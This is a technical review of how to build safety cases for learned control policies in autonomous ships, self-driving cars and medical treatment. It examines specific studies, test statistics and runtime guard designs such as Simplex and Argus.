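The policy's choice is unrestricted only when no collision threatens. Learning therefore mostly covers matters the rules leave open, such as how to reach the destination efficiently, and a reviewer can check the rest as ordinary software.

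### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their program applies the formalised rules in the right order of priority. They also prove that a policy limited to the permitted actions produces trajectories that comply with those rules. They don't prove that the ship never collides, although there were no collisions in their tests.

The proof establishes little about the emergency rule, which applies in the situation where a mistake would matter most. Krasowski and Althoff say that they can't verify whether their emergency manoeuvre minimises the risk of a collision, because the COLREGs don't specify how a ship should do this. Their formula requires the ship to carry out "the emergency manoeuvre", which they define as whatever their controller does, so the ship complies by definition.

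The proof for giving way also assumes that the search finds a suitable manoeuvre. Every manoeuvre the search returns complies with the rules, but nobody has shown that it always returns one.

A safety case would have to defend several assumptions as well:

| Assumption | When it could fail |
|---|---|
| There is only one other vessel, and no fixed obstacles or traffic lanes. | Near most coasts and ports |
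| Both vessels have engines. | When the ship meets a sailing boat |
| The policy knows the other ship's position, course and speed exactly. | Whenever the radar or cameras are slightly wrong |
| While the policy gives way, the other ship keeps its course and speed. | If the other ship turns unexpectedly |
| In the emergency check, the other ship stays below 10 metres per second (19 knots) and accelerates at no more than 0.045 metres per second squared. | If the other ship is a fast ferry or a nimble boat |

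The acceleration limit assumed for the other vessel looks too low even for large ships. The container ship that the policy steers in the simulator can accelerate at 0.24 metres per second squared, more than five times that limit. If it met an identical ship, that ship could leave the region the emergency check treats as reachable. Krasowski and Althoff say that the limits must cover everything real vessels can do, so somebody would need to justify this one with measurements of the vessels the ship is likely to meet.

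The assumption of a single other vessel is harder to relax, because the COLREGs can conflict when there are more. If one ship approaches from the left and another from the right, the policy may have to stand on for the first and turn for the second. The regulations don't specify how to resolve this conflict, and Krasowski and Althoff conclude that regulators need to do so before anyone can prove compliance in such traffic.

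### The cost of adding the restriction later

Krasowski and Althoff tested their method on 600 artificial encounters, with ten separately trained copies of each policy. They compared it with a policy that could choose any action but earned reward for following the rules:

| Policy | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
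| Same policy, restricted only after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Restricted throughout training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding compliance was clearly not enough to prevent violations. Restricting the policy after training stopped them but almost halved its success rate, probably because the restriction led it into states it had rarely met in training. A policy trained under the restriction lost only about four percentage points. Evidence about a policy's performance therefore applies only to the combination of policy and restriction that the developers tested.

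By the rule of three, 600 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1 in 200 for any one copy. In these encounters, the other ship followed a nearly straight course and didn't react, so the tests included ships that failed to give way but not ships that swerved.

Krasowski and Althoff also tested the policies on 49 close encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the United States. The restricted policies again had no collisions, but the unrestricted ones collided in only about 2 of 490 runs. With so few collisions to prevent, this test provides very little evidence of how well the restriction works.

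### Training on the policy's own violations

Developers can also try to make the policy better at following traffic rules. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) uses falsification during training. In each round, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the movements of a second ship until the policy breaks a rule. The developers add that scenario to a pool of 1,024 and train the policy on scenarios drawn from the pool.

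The second ship has to follow the rules too. Otherwise the algorithm could simply make it ram the policy's ship, and the policy would learn little about its mistakes.

The algorithm must also handle runs in which the ships never come near each other. A rule such as "if you are crossing, give way" is satisfied whenever no ships cross, so a policy can have a high compliance rate without ever having to give way. Müller and colleagues therefore search first for a scenario in which a rule applies, and then for one in which the policy breaks it.

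They compared ordinary training with training by three search algorithms, on 10,000 random scenarios:

| | Ordinary training | Training on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Runs in which a give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| All runs without a violation | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

The third row suggests a large improvement, since the policies broke the rules about half as often when a rule applied. But they also got into more encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, a drop no bigger than the typical variation between training runs. A safety case needs both figures, because compliance per encounter alone would overstate the benefit to other ships, and the share of clean runs alone would hide how badly the original policy behaved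 when it had to give way.

The benefit was much clearer on deliberately difficult scenarios. Compliance when a rule applied rose from 35.9% to at least 71.7%, which still left violations in up to 28.3% of those cases. The share of all runs without a violation rose from 57.6% to at least 86.7%. However, these scenarios came from the pools used to train the new policies, so the new policies, unlike the original, had practised on similar situations.

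Arrivals may have dropped partly because each run lasts 20 minutes and some ships were late after a wide detour. Müller and colleagues suggest combining their training method with a safeguard that blocks rule-breaking actions, since training alone can't guarantee compliance.

### Learned attackers in a ship simulator

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a finished collision-avoidance system without seeing inside it. It uses co-simulation, which links separate models of the engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts. Each supplier can provide its model as a sealed file, so a tester can study the whole ship without access to anyone's software.

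In this study, a learned policy controls the attackers, while the ship under test follows a simple hand-written rule. When another ship threatens it, it cuts its throttle to half and turns right by a fixed angle. It can respond to only one ship at a time. The attacking policy, trained with RL, controls two ships that can each choose up to five new waypoints, and it earns reward for causing a collision.

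Sitorus and colleagues trained attackers with three RL algorithms and tested them on the 100 starting conditions used in training. The attackers caused collisions in 68, 58 and 54 of those conditions. In one case, two attackers failed because the ship under test was much faster than theirs, but the third succeeded with a wide approach and a sharp turn. If the testers had used only one of the two attackers that failed, they might have recorded that case as safe.

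In two other cases the paper describes, none of the three attackers caused a collision, but the attacking ships had no feasible way to intercept the ship under test. A ship with no collision avoidance at all might also have passed, so these results aren't evidence of good collision avoidance. Verifiers need to show that an attack could have succeeded before they count its failure as evidence for a policy.

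A further experiment shows that such evidence can quickly go out of date. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the ship's response from a right turn to a left turn, the best attacker's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After more training against both versions, the attacker caused collisions in 55% of cases, so the earlier drop was not good evidence that turning left was much safer. Developers who retrain a policy would also have to retrain the attacker, which took five days or more per training run in this study.

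Unlike the second ship in Müller and colleagues' method, the attacking ships don't have to obey the COLREGs, and they have no collision-avoidance system. Some of the collisions may therefore involve behaviour that no real crew would choose, even though the reward favours smooth courses. Such a collision shows a situation the system can't handle, and the developers then have to decide whether that situation belongs in the operating domain.

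### Policies in one of the busiest straits

Most of this research involves two or three ships in open water. *JAXNAVISIM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a simulator from a year of ship-tracking records covering more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. A policy takes over one large cargo ship or tanker and adjusts its course every ten seconds, while the surrounding ships repeat their recorded movements. The simulator records a collision when two hulls overlap.

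These are the main results for one group of anchorages, from 7,600 test trips:

| Policy | Reached its destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded ships | 89.4% | 20.4% |
| Imitation, then RL in the simulator (ReinFlow) | 92.5% | 21.3% |
| RL from the records (QC-FQL) | 92.0% | 20.3% |
| Best of 16 imitated plans, as scored by RL (DEAS-BoN) | 96.7% | 20.5% |
| Imitation with a separate safety layer | 89.6% | 1.1% |

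RL brought more ships to their destinations, but about one trip in five still involved a collision. In the other three anchorage groups, too, ReinFlow and QC-FQL increased arrivals while the collision rate stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the rate for imitation. In the most crowded group, the imitating policy collided on 45% of trips. Its median closest approach to another ship was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres for the real ships.

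The results also confirm for ships what open-loop tests of driving policies had suggested, that a policy can match recorded behavior closely and still fail at its task. A model that predicted each ship's whole track in advance stayed closest to the recorded tracks in all four anchorage groups, but in the first group it reached the destination on only 53% of trips.

Arrivals and safety improved together in some of the traffic lanes and junctions, where copies of the policy steered all the qualifying ships at once. At one junction, an RL method that keeps the policy close to the imitated behaviour raised arrivals from 94.6% to 99.6% and cut collisions from 13.3% to 10.4%. It also improved both figures at the other junction and, very slightly, in the eastern lanes. In the western lanes, it cut collisions from 11.5% to 6.6%, but arrivals fell from 94% to 43%. A developer therefore can't assume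 that arrivals and safety always improve together or that they always conflict.

The safety layer predicts where nearby ships will be if they keep their present speed and direction. If the policy's plan would cause a collision, the layer slows the ship or changes its course. Across the four anchorage groups, the layer reduced collisions to between 1.1% and 3.4% of trips with little effect on arrivals. Even the lowest of these rates would mean about 85 collisions in three months in the first anchorage group, or nearly one a day. The layer stopped reducing collisions when Pham and colleagues added independent errors of 10 metres or more to the positions of other ships.

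The simulator may exaggerate the danger because the recorded ships in the anchorages can't move aside as real crews would. It may also put a turning ship in slightly the wrong place, because the records are about three minutes apart and it fills the gaps with straight lines. But the basic motion model doesn't enforce realistic limits on acceleration, so a policy might escape a collision with a manoeuvre that a real tanker couldn't make. Pham and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't validate policies for use on real ships. It also doesn't measure whether policies follow the COLREGs, so a policy could have a low collision rate because it relies on other ships to keep clear.

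### How close is this to a safety case?

Krasowski and Althoff's proof and the three sets of test results could serve as evidence in a safety case, but none of them comes with one. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes how to organise the evidence about AI within a ship's overall safety case, using a hypothetical collision-avoidance system as its example.

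They rely on IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2024. It extends an existing standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, to systems that use AI. Engineers classify the AI in two ways. The level describes its role. At level A1, it can make decisions automatically as part of a safety-related system, and at level A2 it can't. The class describes how well engineers can assure it:

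| Class | Meaning | Example from Barker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing safety standards are enough. | A rule-based system that doesn't learn in operation |
| 2 | Engineers can fill the gaps in existing standards with additional methods. | A learned perception component with backup |
| 3 | No known methods reduce the risk enough. | An RL controller that keeps learning in operation |

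Barker and colleagues put their collision-avoidance system in class 2 and, for a fully autonomous ship, at level A1. They assume that it doesn't learn in operation and that other sensors, such as radar, back up its cameras.

The only detailed part is the specification of the training data, which covers the types of object, the weather, the quality of the labels and the number of people who draw them. These are sensible requirements for a component that recognises ships, but they don't help show that the system will turn at the right time. The radar backup has the same limitation, because it can detect a ship that the camera missed but not a bad manoeuvre chosen by the policy.

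For a steering policy, their table would need different entries. It could list types of encounter, with the number, size and speed of the ships involved, instead of types of object. It could set limits on rule violations per encounter and per voyage in place of label accuracy. Experienced mariners could judge manoeuvres that no formula can assess, and the safety case could report how often they disagreed.

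Barker and colleagues also suggest ways to move a system out of class 3, such as stopping it from learning in operation and having a simpler system check its decisions. A policy like Krasowski and Althoff's has both features, so it could belong in class 2. The engineers would still have to justify the assumptions behind the checks, including the one about how quickly other ships can accelerate.

Barker and colleagues recommend deploying the ship under human control in a limited area first, then extending its autonomy as evidence accumulates. But a good record at level A2, where a person approves every manoeuvre, would not show how the policy handles the results of its own mistakes at level A1.

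Dong and colleagues have published a safety argument for an autonomous underwater vehicle whose learned component classifies what the vehicle encounters but doesn't choose where it goes. Like Barker and colleagues' data requirements, the argument does not cover most of what makes it difficult to show that a steering policy is safe.

When Barker and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the IMO was still developing its code for autonomous ships, and they expected it to adopt a mandatory version by 2032. They said most developers had so far argued for the safety of each vessel separately and within narrow operating limits.

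## What do the driving safety cases show?

SMIRK is an emergency brake that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its learned component, published along with the software and data. The case is a useful benchmark for other driving cases because the learned component only recognises pedestrians, and a fixed rule decides when to brake.

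When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and meets a few common-sense rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The safety case rests on labelled images and a very narrow operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Engineers who had not helped develop the networks tested them on about 209,000 simulated images:

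| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The two networks together met every limit, but their miss rate for one person was higher than the average. The test images show three people: a woman, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. Each person appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the system missed him in roughly 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, who passed, but report no such check for the construction worker. A wrong rejection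 is also hard to undo, because the system keeps ignoring an object after rejecting it.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, SMIRK sent a brake command as soon as the radar issued an alert. The car still hit two pedestrians, who had started 15 and 20 metres away. In one of these collisions, the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Even moderate braking should have cut it to about 10, so a reviewer would want to know whether the brakes worked.

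Reviewers can find problems like these because they can count errors on labelled images and use the fixed rule to predict the effect of each error. They can't do either for a component that chooses its own actions.

### A small car at a crossroads

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) builds a safety case for the QCar, a small-scale car for teaching and research. Imrie and colleagues contrast this safety case with AMLAS-RL. Researchers at York University in Toronto (not the University of York, which developed AMLAS) had already used RL to teach the car to cross a junction without traffic lights.

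Up to four cars meet at the junction. The learned policy takes in laser distance readings and the states of the cars, scores each possible action and chooses the one with the highest score. Conventional software does the steering.

The researchers trained policies at several levels. A level-0 car makes preset moves whatever the others do. A level-1 car learns to drive among level-0 cars and becomes cautious. A level-2 car learns among level-1 cars and becomes aggressive. An adaptive policy combines levels 1 and 2.

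Sivakumar's hazard analysis produces two goals, which are to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. These are the main requirements on the policy:

| Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Slow down if it detects that another car has reached the collision area first. | A car that fails to detect another car and hits it hasn't broken this rule. |
| Don't cross first if it detects another car in the collision area. | The same |
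| Don't try to cross first if its policy has a lower level than the other cars' policies. | Nobody tells the car what level the others have, and the rule doesn't cover two cars at the same level. |
| With the adaptive policy, avoid a collision at least 96% of the time. | This allows a collision on one crossing in 25, and Sivakumar doesn't explain why that is tolerable. |
| With the adaptive policy, have a success rate at least 2% better than an existing controller's. | The existing controller must itself be safe. |

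None of these requirements mentions acceleration. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways to avoid hitting other cars, so a car that suddenly sped up while alone at the junction would not violate any of the requirements.

The evidence comes from four scenarios, in which car 1 is the one that the safety case covers:

| Scenario | Cautious cars (level 1) | Aggressive cars (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
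| 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 (turning left), 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 (turning right) |

All the cars crossed safely in all four scenarios. But the 96% requirement applies to the adaptive policy, and no car in these scenarios used it. Even if car 1 had used it, four crossings would have been far too few to show that it met the requirement. If the researchers ran each scenario once, the results are compatible with a collision rate of up to 53%. They would need 74 crossings without a collision to show a success rate of at least 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage over a controller that succeeds 94% of the time, they would need about 1,900 crossings with each.

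Sivakumar also describes the results as both simulation and hardware results. A safety case has to make clear whether real cars drove, because a clean run in a simulator is weaker evidence than one in a real car.

The same four results serve as evidence for three claims in the argument: that the requirements are valid, that the policy meets them, and that it still meets them once installed in the car. They are poor evidence for the first claim, because a car can pass a test of the wrong requirement. Borg and colleagues instead validated SMIRK's requirements with a formal inspection, in which reviewers from several organisations checked the document separately and then compared the problems they found.

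Sivakumar applied only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS, because the researchers had already trained and tested the policy. The omitted stages cover data, learning and verification. Sivakumar thinks they are very unlikely to be relevant, but a reviewer of a finished policy still needs to know what it was trained on, what behaviour its reward encouraged and whether independent testers tried to make it fail.

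Training is especially important here because a level-2 car learned to drive among cautious cars, so it may drive as if others will give way. If two such cars meet, each could keep going as if the other will stop. Three of them met safely in scenario 1, but with a data argument, this would have been identified as a situation to test many times.

Engineers could do much of the missing work after training. They could log the states that the policy visits, compare the simulator with the real car and ask a separate team to design new tests. But to use the requirements to shape the training, they would have to train the policy again. The SMIRK team also started with a prototype and applied AMLAS later, but they completed all six stages.

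### One network from camera to path

Two of the QCar requirements depend on what the car "detects", but its network doesn't output a list of detected cars for a tester to check. End-to-end driving creates the same problem on a larger scale.

In a conventional self-driving car, separate modules detect other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the steering and speed. Each module passes only a summary to the next, and the summary leaves out information. A detector might report a pedestrian's position but not that she is looking at her phone. Its developers may also spend months improving its detection score without making the car drive much better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes end-to-end driving as a response to these problems. Developers train the whole system for the final task of turning sensor data into a path or a set of controls.

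The network can be designed to produce intermediate results that engineers can inspect. UniAD, for example, still detects and tracks road users, though its developers organised these tasks around planning. An engineer can look at its list of detected pedestrians, but the list no longer determines what the car does.

If SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, because the braking rule depends on the detector's output. A planner inside an end-to-end network can use thousands of internal values that don't appear in the network's list of detected objects. It might slow down for a pedestrian who isn't on the list, or hit one who is. For such a network, engineers therefore can't translate "the car must stop for pedestrians" into "the detector must find pedestrians in 95% of images".

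The list can still help engineers investigate a failure. They can also test whether the planner responds to a pedestrian by running the same simulated scene with and without her. If the car takes the same path at the same speed both times, it either had no need to react or failed to detect her. An engineer can usually tell which from how far the car was from her.

But the main safety claims have to be about the path the car takes. The image alone doesn't determine the right path, because a car may need to turn left at a junction on one trip and right on another, so developers also give the network a route command. Because errors can compound, the evidence has to come largely from closed-loop tests.

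### Should the car obey its passenger?

Some end-to-end systems, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, take instructions in ordinary language along with camera images, and produce driving actions and a written explanation. SimLingo, one such model, drives in the CARLA simulator. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) consider the hazard that a passenger may tell the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian.

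Yu and colleagues propose two argument patterns in GSN, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but might never reach its destination. To fill in the patterns, they list nine situations, including intersections, lane changes and reversing. For each situation, they work out what could happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction and what should happen if it obeyed a safe one. An ordinary hazard analysis doesn't include the second step.

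One branch of the argument runs roughly like this:

- **Claim:** SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. (The context notes limit this to the CARLA simulator.)
- **Sub-claim:** it can reject dangerous instructions.
- **Sub-claim:** it can do so at an intersection.
- **Evidence:** something suitable from SimLingo's existing documents.

The last line describes the procedure that Yu and colleagues give for completing a branch. This branch is closer to a placeholder than to a finished argument. The procedure has no step for running a new test, and doesn't specify what to do if the documents contain nothing suitable. Yu and colleagues describe no tests of their own, so the claim can only be as strong as whatever SimLingo's developers measured. The claim also has no threshold, so a car that rejected only half of all dangerous instructions would count as "able to reject" them, even though it would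 be unsafe to ride in.

Better evidence might be 500 simulated runs in which a passenger gives a dangerous instruction at an intersection. If the car wrongly obeyed 5 times, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.1%. Another 500 runs with safe instructions would measure how often the car refused without good reason.

Somebody would have to decide which instructions were dangerous. As Yu and colleagues say, this depends heavily on context. "Turn left" may be safe now but dangerous two seconds later, when an oncoming car is closer. At a yellow light, two good drivers may disagree about whether to go.

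The patterns also don't cover most of the driving. Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, but the list doesn't include avoiding collisions when nobody has given an instruction. Rejecting an instruction only helps if what the car does instead is safe.

The car's written explanations can't fill this gap. A network could generate text saying the car is slowing for a pedestrian when it isn't. Testers could count how often the explanations don't match the car's actions, but even a perfect match wouldn't show that the actions were safe.

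### Counterarguments, and a spreadsheet of evidence

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires safety case writers to look for defeaters, which are reasons their claims might be false. The writers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. This helps address Leveson's complaint about one-sided evidence.

Defeaters could be especially useful for end-to-end driving, where a network may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Here is an invented example:

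- **Claim:** the car stops for pedestrians at crossings.
- **Defeater:** in most of the training examples, the car in front had also stopped, so the network may have learned to react to brake lights instead of pedestrians.
- **Response:** test the car at crossings with no other traffic. If it stops reliably, the tests answer the defeater. If it doesn't, the developers have to retrain it or withdraw the claim.

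Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end system from Wayve, a self-driving company in London. One of the researchers is a safety engineer at Wayve. They divide the argument into three phases (requirements, testing and the period after deployment) and then into 15 stages of work. For each stage they consider five factors (people, machines, methods, materials and working environment) and add a separate check on the evidence for each factor. This makes at least 150 sub-cases, so they record them in spreadsheets.

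The claim that matters most for a learned policy is probably the one about its data. In the published spreadsheet, it is part of this chain:

- **Claim:** the vehicle is acceptably safe.
- **Restated claim:** the vehicle meets all its requirements. (A side claim adds that the requirements are complete and correct.)
- **Sub-claim:** the materials for analysing the requirements are appropriate.
- **Evidence:** a document that puts the requirements in order of priority.
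- **Check on the evidence:** a validation report, and a score from OASISS, a method for rating the datasets used to train and test self-driving systems.

The chain ends with document titles. Chen and colleagues don't give the score, a pass mark or a description of the data. They call the dataset "the key artefact" for an end-to-end system, but the dataset has no row in the spreadsheet and is represented only by the score. Wayve may well have the reports, but the published version contains placeholders for them, so an outsider can't judge whether the data are sufficient.

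The other two spreadsheets in the paper have the same limitation. In one, the evidence that Wayve's testers are suitable is their CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. Good testers make good tests more likely, but a reviewer also needs to know how often the car crashed. Those results would belong with the materials for the testing phase, in one of the 12 spreadsheets that the paper doesn't show.

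The spreadsheets also have no column for defeaters (doubts), and the three in the paper don't record any. Chen and colleagues mention that adding doubts would make the diagram "massive". If the writers leave them out for that reason, they lose the main advantage of Assurance 2.0 over older methods.

Chen and colleagues say that their framework ensures complete coverage of the safety arguments. Dividing the work into stages helps ensure that nobody forgets a stage, but covering every hazard depends on the side claim that the requirements are complete. Chen and colleagues also suggest using the framework for aircraft, with different standards at the second level. That flexibility is convenient, but it also means that the framework does little to solve the problem of a network with no boundary between perception and planning.

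### What companies publish, and what fleet miles prove

Guidance such as the UL 4600 standard describes what a safety case for a self-driving car should contain. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Carlan and Wagner, 2024) presents a framework developed over years of work with the industry. Such frameworks combine argument templates with advice on how to use them. A template can help outsiders see which claims a company should make, but they need the company's evidence to judge whether those claims are true.

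Outsiders often can't see a complete safety case. Sivakumar explains that publishing one could reveal the system's design to competitors or attackers. The documents can also be huge. One for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents. A company can publish its fleet's crash record while revealing much less, and that record comes from real roads. But it may not apply to the software the cars run today.

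Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles on the roads where a driverless fleet operates. (All the fleet figures are invented.) By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. At 5 million miles a week, this would take 60 weeks. If the company updates the software every eight weeks, each version drives only 40 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on one version's death rate would be 7.5 per 100 million miles.

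The company could combine the miles from eight versions. If they covered 320 million miles without a death, the average death rate across the versions would probably be below the human rate. But the newest version could be much worse than the average. If it were three times as deadly as human drivers, it would still have a 30% chance of driving its 40 million miles without killing anybody.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. If human drivers would have caused 40 injury crashes over the same 40 million miles, and the new version caused 20, the 95% upper bound on its expected number of crashes would be about 29. That is good evidence that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because the software's rare failures might be unusually severe. The comparison also has to use human drivers on similar roads and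 in similar weather. If people helped the cars remotely, the record is evidence about the cars and the helpers together.

A company can also argue that an old record still applies because the update changed very little. This argument needs care, because a version that drives identically on 99% of miles but is 100 times as dangerous on the other 1% is about twice as dangerous overall. An engineer who changes the overtaking rule in conventional modular software can trace which other parts use it, but retraining an end-to-end network to overtake better may also change how it behaves at crossings.

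Chen and colleagues' post-deployment spreadsheet includes a stage for managing such changes. They suggest assessing the impact of each change, repeating the tests and updating the safety case. One of their methods for assessing impact is to break the system down by function, which is hard when a single network performs all the functions.

Engineers can instead run both versions on recorded drives, find where the planned paths differ and simulate what would happen next. This focuses the testing on what has changed, but the recordings contain only situations that the old version got into. If the new version merges into smaller gaps, the recordings may contain no examples of what happens when the driver behind refuses to slow down.

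## How much can runtime guards, human supervisors and monitoring contribute?

A runtime guard is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. If engineers can show that the guard always works, they don't have to show that the policy always does. A company that retrains its driving network would then have less evidence to collect again.

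The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that typically halts the system, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers and updating control software on running systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't need to do everything the policy does. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) expect most systems with learned components to need a design that takes responsibility for safety away from the learned part, because no known method gives hard evidence that a neural network will behave as intended in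 every situation.

The argument works like this. Call a state recoverable if the fallback could take over there and prevent harm. The guard lets an action through only if every state it could lead to is recoverable, and otherwise the fallback takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays in recoverable states, however bad the policy is. The safety case has to defend three claims:

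- The guard's model is right, so its predictions include what actually happens next.
- The guard detects danger early enough for the fallback to act.
- A safe fallback exists from every state that the guard permits.

### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake. If the guard and brakes take $\tau$ seconds to respond and the car then slows by $b$ metres per second squared, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is

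$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $b = 6$, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and 33.3 metres while braking. The guard must therefore step in when the obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If one of its assumptions is wrong, the car hits the obstacle:

| What the guard gets wrong | Speed at impact (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (the car just stops in time) |
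| The obstacle is 5 metres closer than measured | 7.7 |
| The response takes 0.9 seconds | 9.8 |
| The road is wet, so the car slows by only 4 metres per second squared | 11.5 |
| All three | 15.4 |

A guard that allowed for all three errors would brake at 73 metres. That would be safer, but the car would also brake for many obstacles that the policy was about to steer around.

The guard also has to look far enough ahead. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), guards that compute during operation mostly give guarantees only over a limited period. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 90 metres in 3 seconds but needs 112 metres to stop on the wet road, even with no delay. A guard that looked only 3 seconds ahead would detect the obstacle too late for the car to stop.

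Engineers can measure braking distances and response times on a test track, which is much easier than predicting what a neural network will do. The results still apply after the developers retrain the policy.

### When the system can't simply stop

A delivery robot in a corridor can usually stop without hurting anyone. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so its guard must also check that there is somewhere safe to stop. Krasowski and Althoff let a ship's policy choose only verified actions, but they couldn't verify that their emergency manoeuvre was the safest one.

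For a patient with sepsis, there may be no safe action. If a guard blocked a vasopressor dose and gave nothing instead, it could leave the patient with dangerously low blood pressure. If it stopped a running infusion, the pressure might collapse within minutes. Repeating the last dose may be reasonable, but only for a short time, because the patient's condition will change.

The remaining fallback is a doctor, and some patients die under a doctor's care too. The safety case therefore has to claim that patients do no worse after the handover than if the policy had never treated them. To support this claim, a hospital would have to show that a doctor can take over within minutes and that the policy hasn't already done damage the doctor can't reverse. A patient who has accumulated 10 litres of excess fluid won't lose it quickly, so the guard must limit the total fluid given as well as the next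 dose.

A fallback can also cause one kind of harm while preventing another. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that guards for driving mainly check for local dangers, such as collisions, rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A guard might repeatedly steer a delivery vehicle away from an obstacle until its battery ran out in an unsafe zone. To prevent this, the guard would have to check before each detour that the vehicle had enough energy left.

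### What a guard can hide

Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and the guard misses one in 1,000 such actions. There will then be one accident every 100,000 hours on average. If the policy proposes a dangerous action every 10 hours after retraining, and the guard's miss rate stays the same, accidents become ten times as frequent.

A 5,000-hour test would probably not reveal the new policy's higher accident rate from accidents alone. The old policy has a 95% chance of completing the test without an accident, and the new policy has a 61% chance. But the guard would intervene about 50 times with the old policy and 500 times with the new one. A safety case should therefore set a maximum acceptable rate of interventions, even if every intervention in the test succeeds.

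Guards also change which states the policy encounters. Krasowski and Althoff's ship policy reached its destination about half as often when they restricted its actions only after training. Imrie and colleagues suggest that engineers might add a guard at the deployment stage, after the log shows a fault. Engineers who do this need to repeat the verification with the guard in place.

Training with the guard in place avoids some of these problems. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) builds the guard into the way the policy generates its actions, so the policy learns with it from the start. Performance still depends on the quality of the safe policy and the monitor. Another risk is that a policy may never learn to avoid dangerous actions if the guard always prevents their consequences. Developers can reduce this risk by lowering the reward each time the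 guard intervenes.

Faults that affect both the policy and the guard are harder to deal with. Suppose each overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would overlook the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a tenth of the policy's errors come from glare that also blinds the guard's camera, both will overlook about one pedestrian in 10,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such shared faults are common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. A radar would help with glare, but not with errors in a map that both components rely on.

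### Argus

Argus is a guard for end-to-end driving networks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested it in the CARLA simulator on the planners UniAD, VAD and TCP. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network builds a map of the car's surroundings from its cameras.
2. The monitor predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next 3 seconds. It enlarges their outlines to allow for errors.
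3. If four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, a rule-based driver takes over. It also takes over if the car gets stuck.
4. After 20 checks in a row without a hazard, the planner gets control back.

On 220 short routes full of hazards, Argus improved all three planners. The researchers also tested it with perfect information about the surroundings, taken directly from the simulator:

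| | Planner alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP: routes completed without a violation | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD: the same | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
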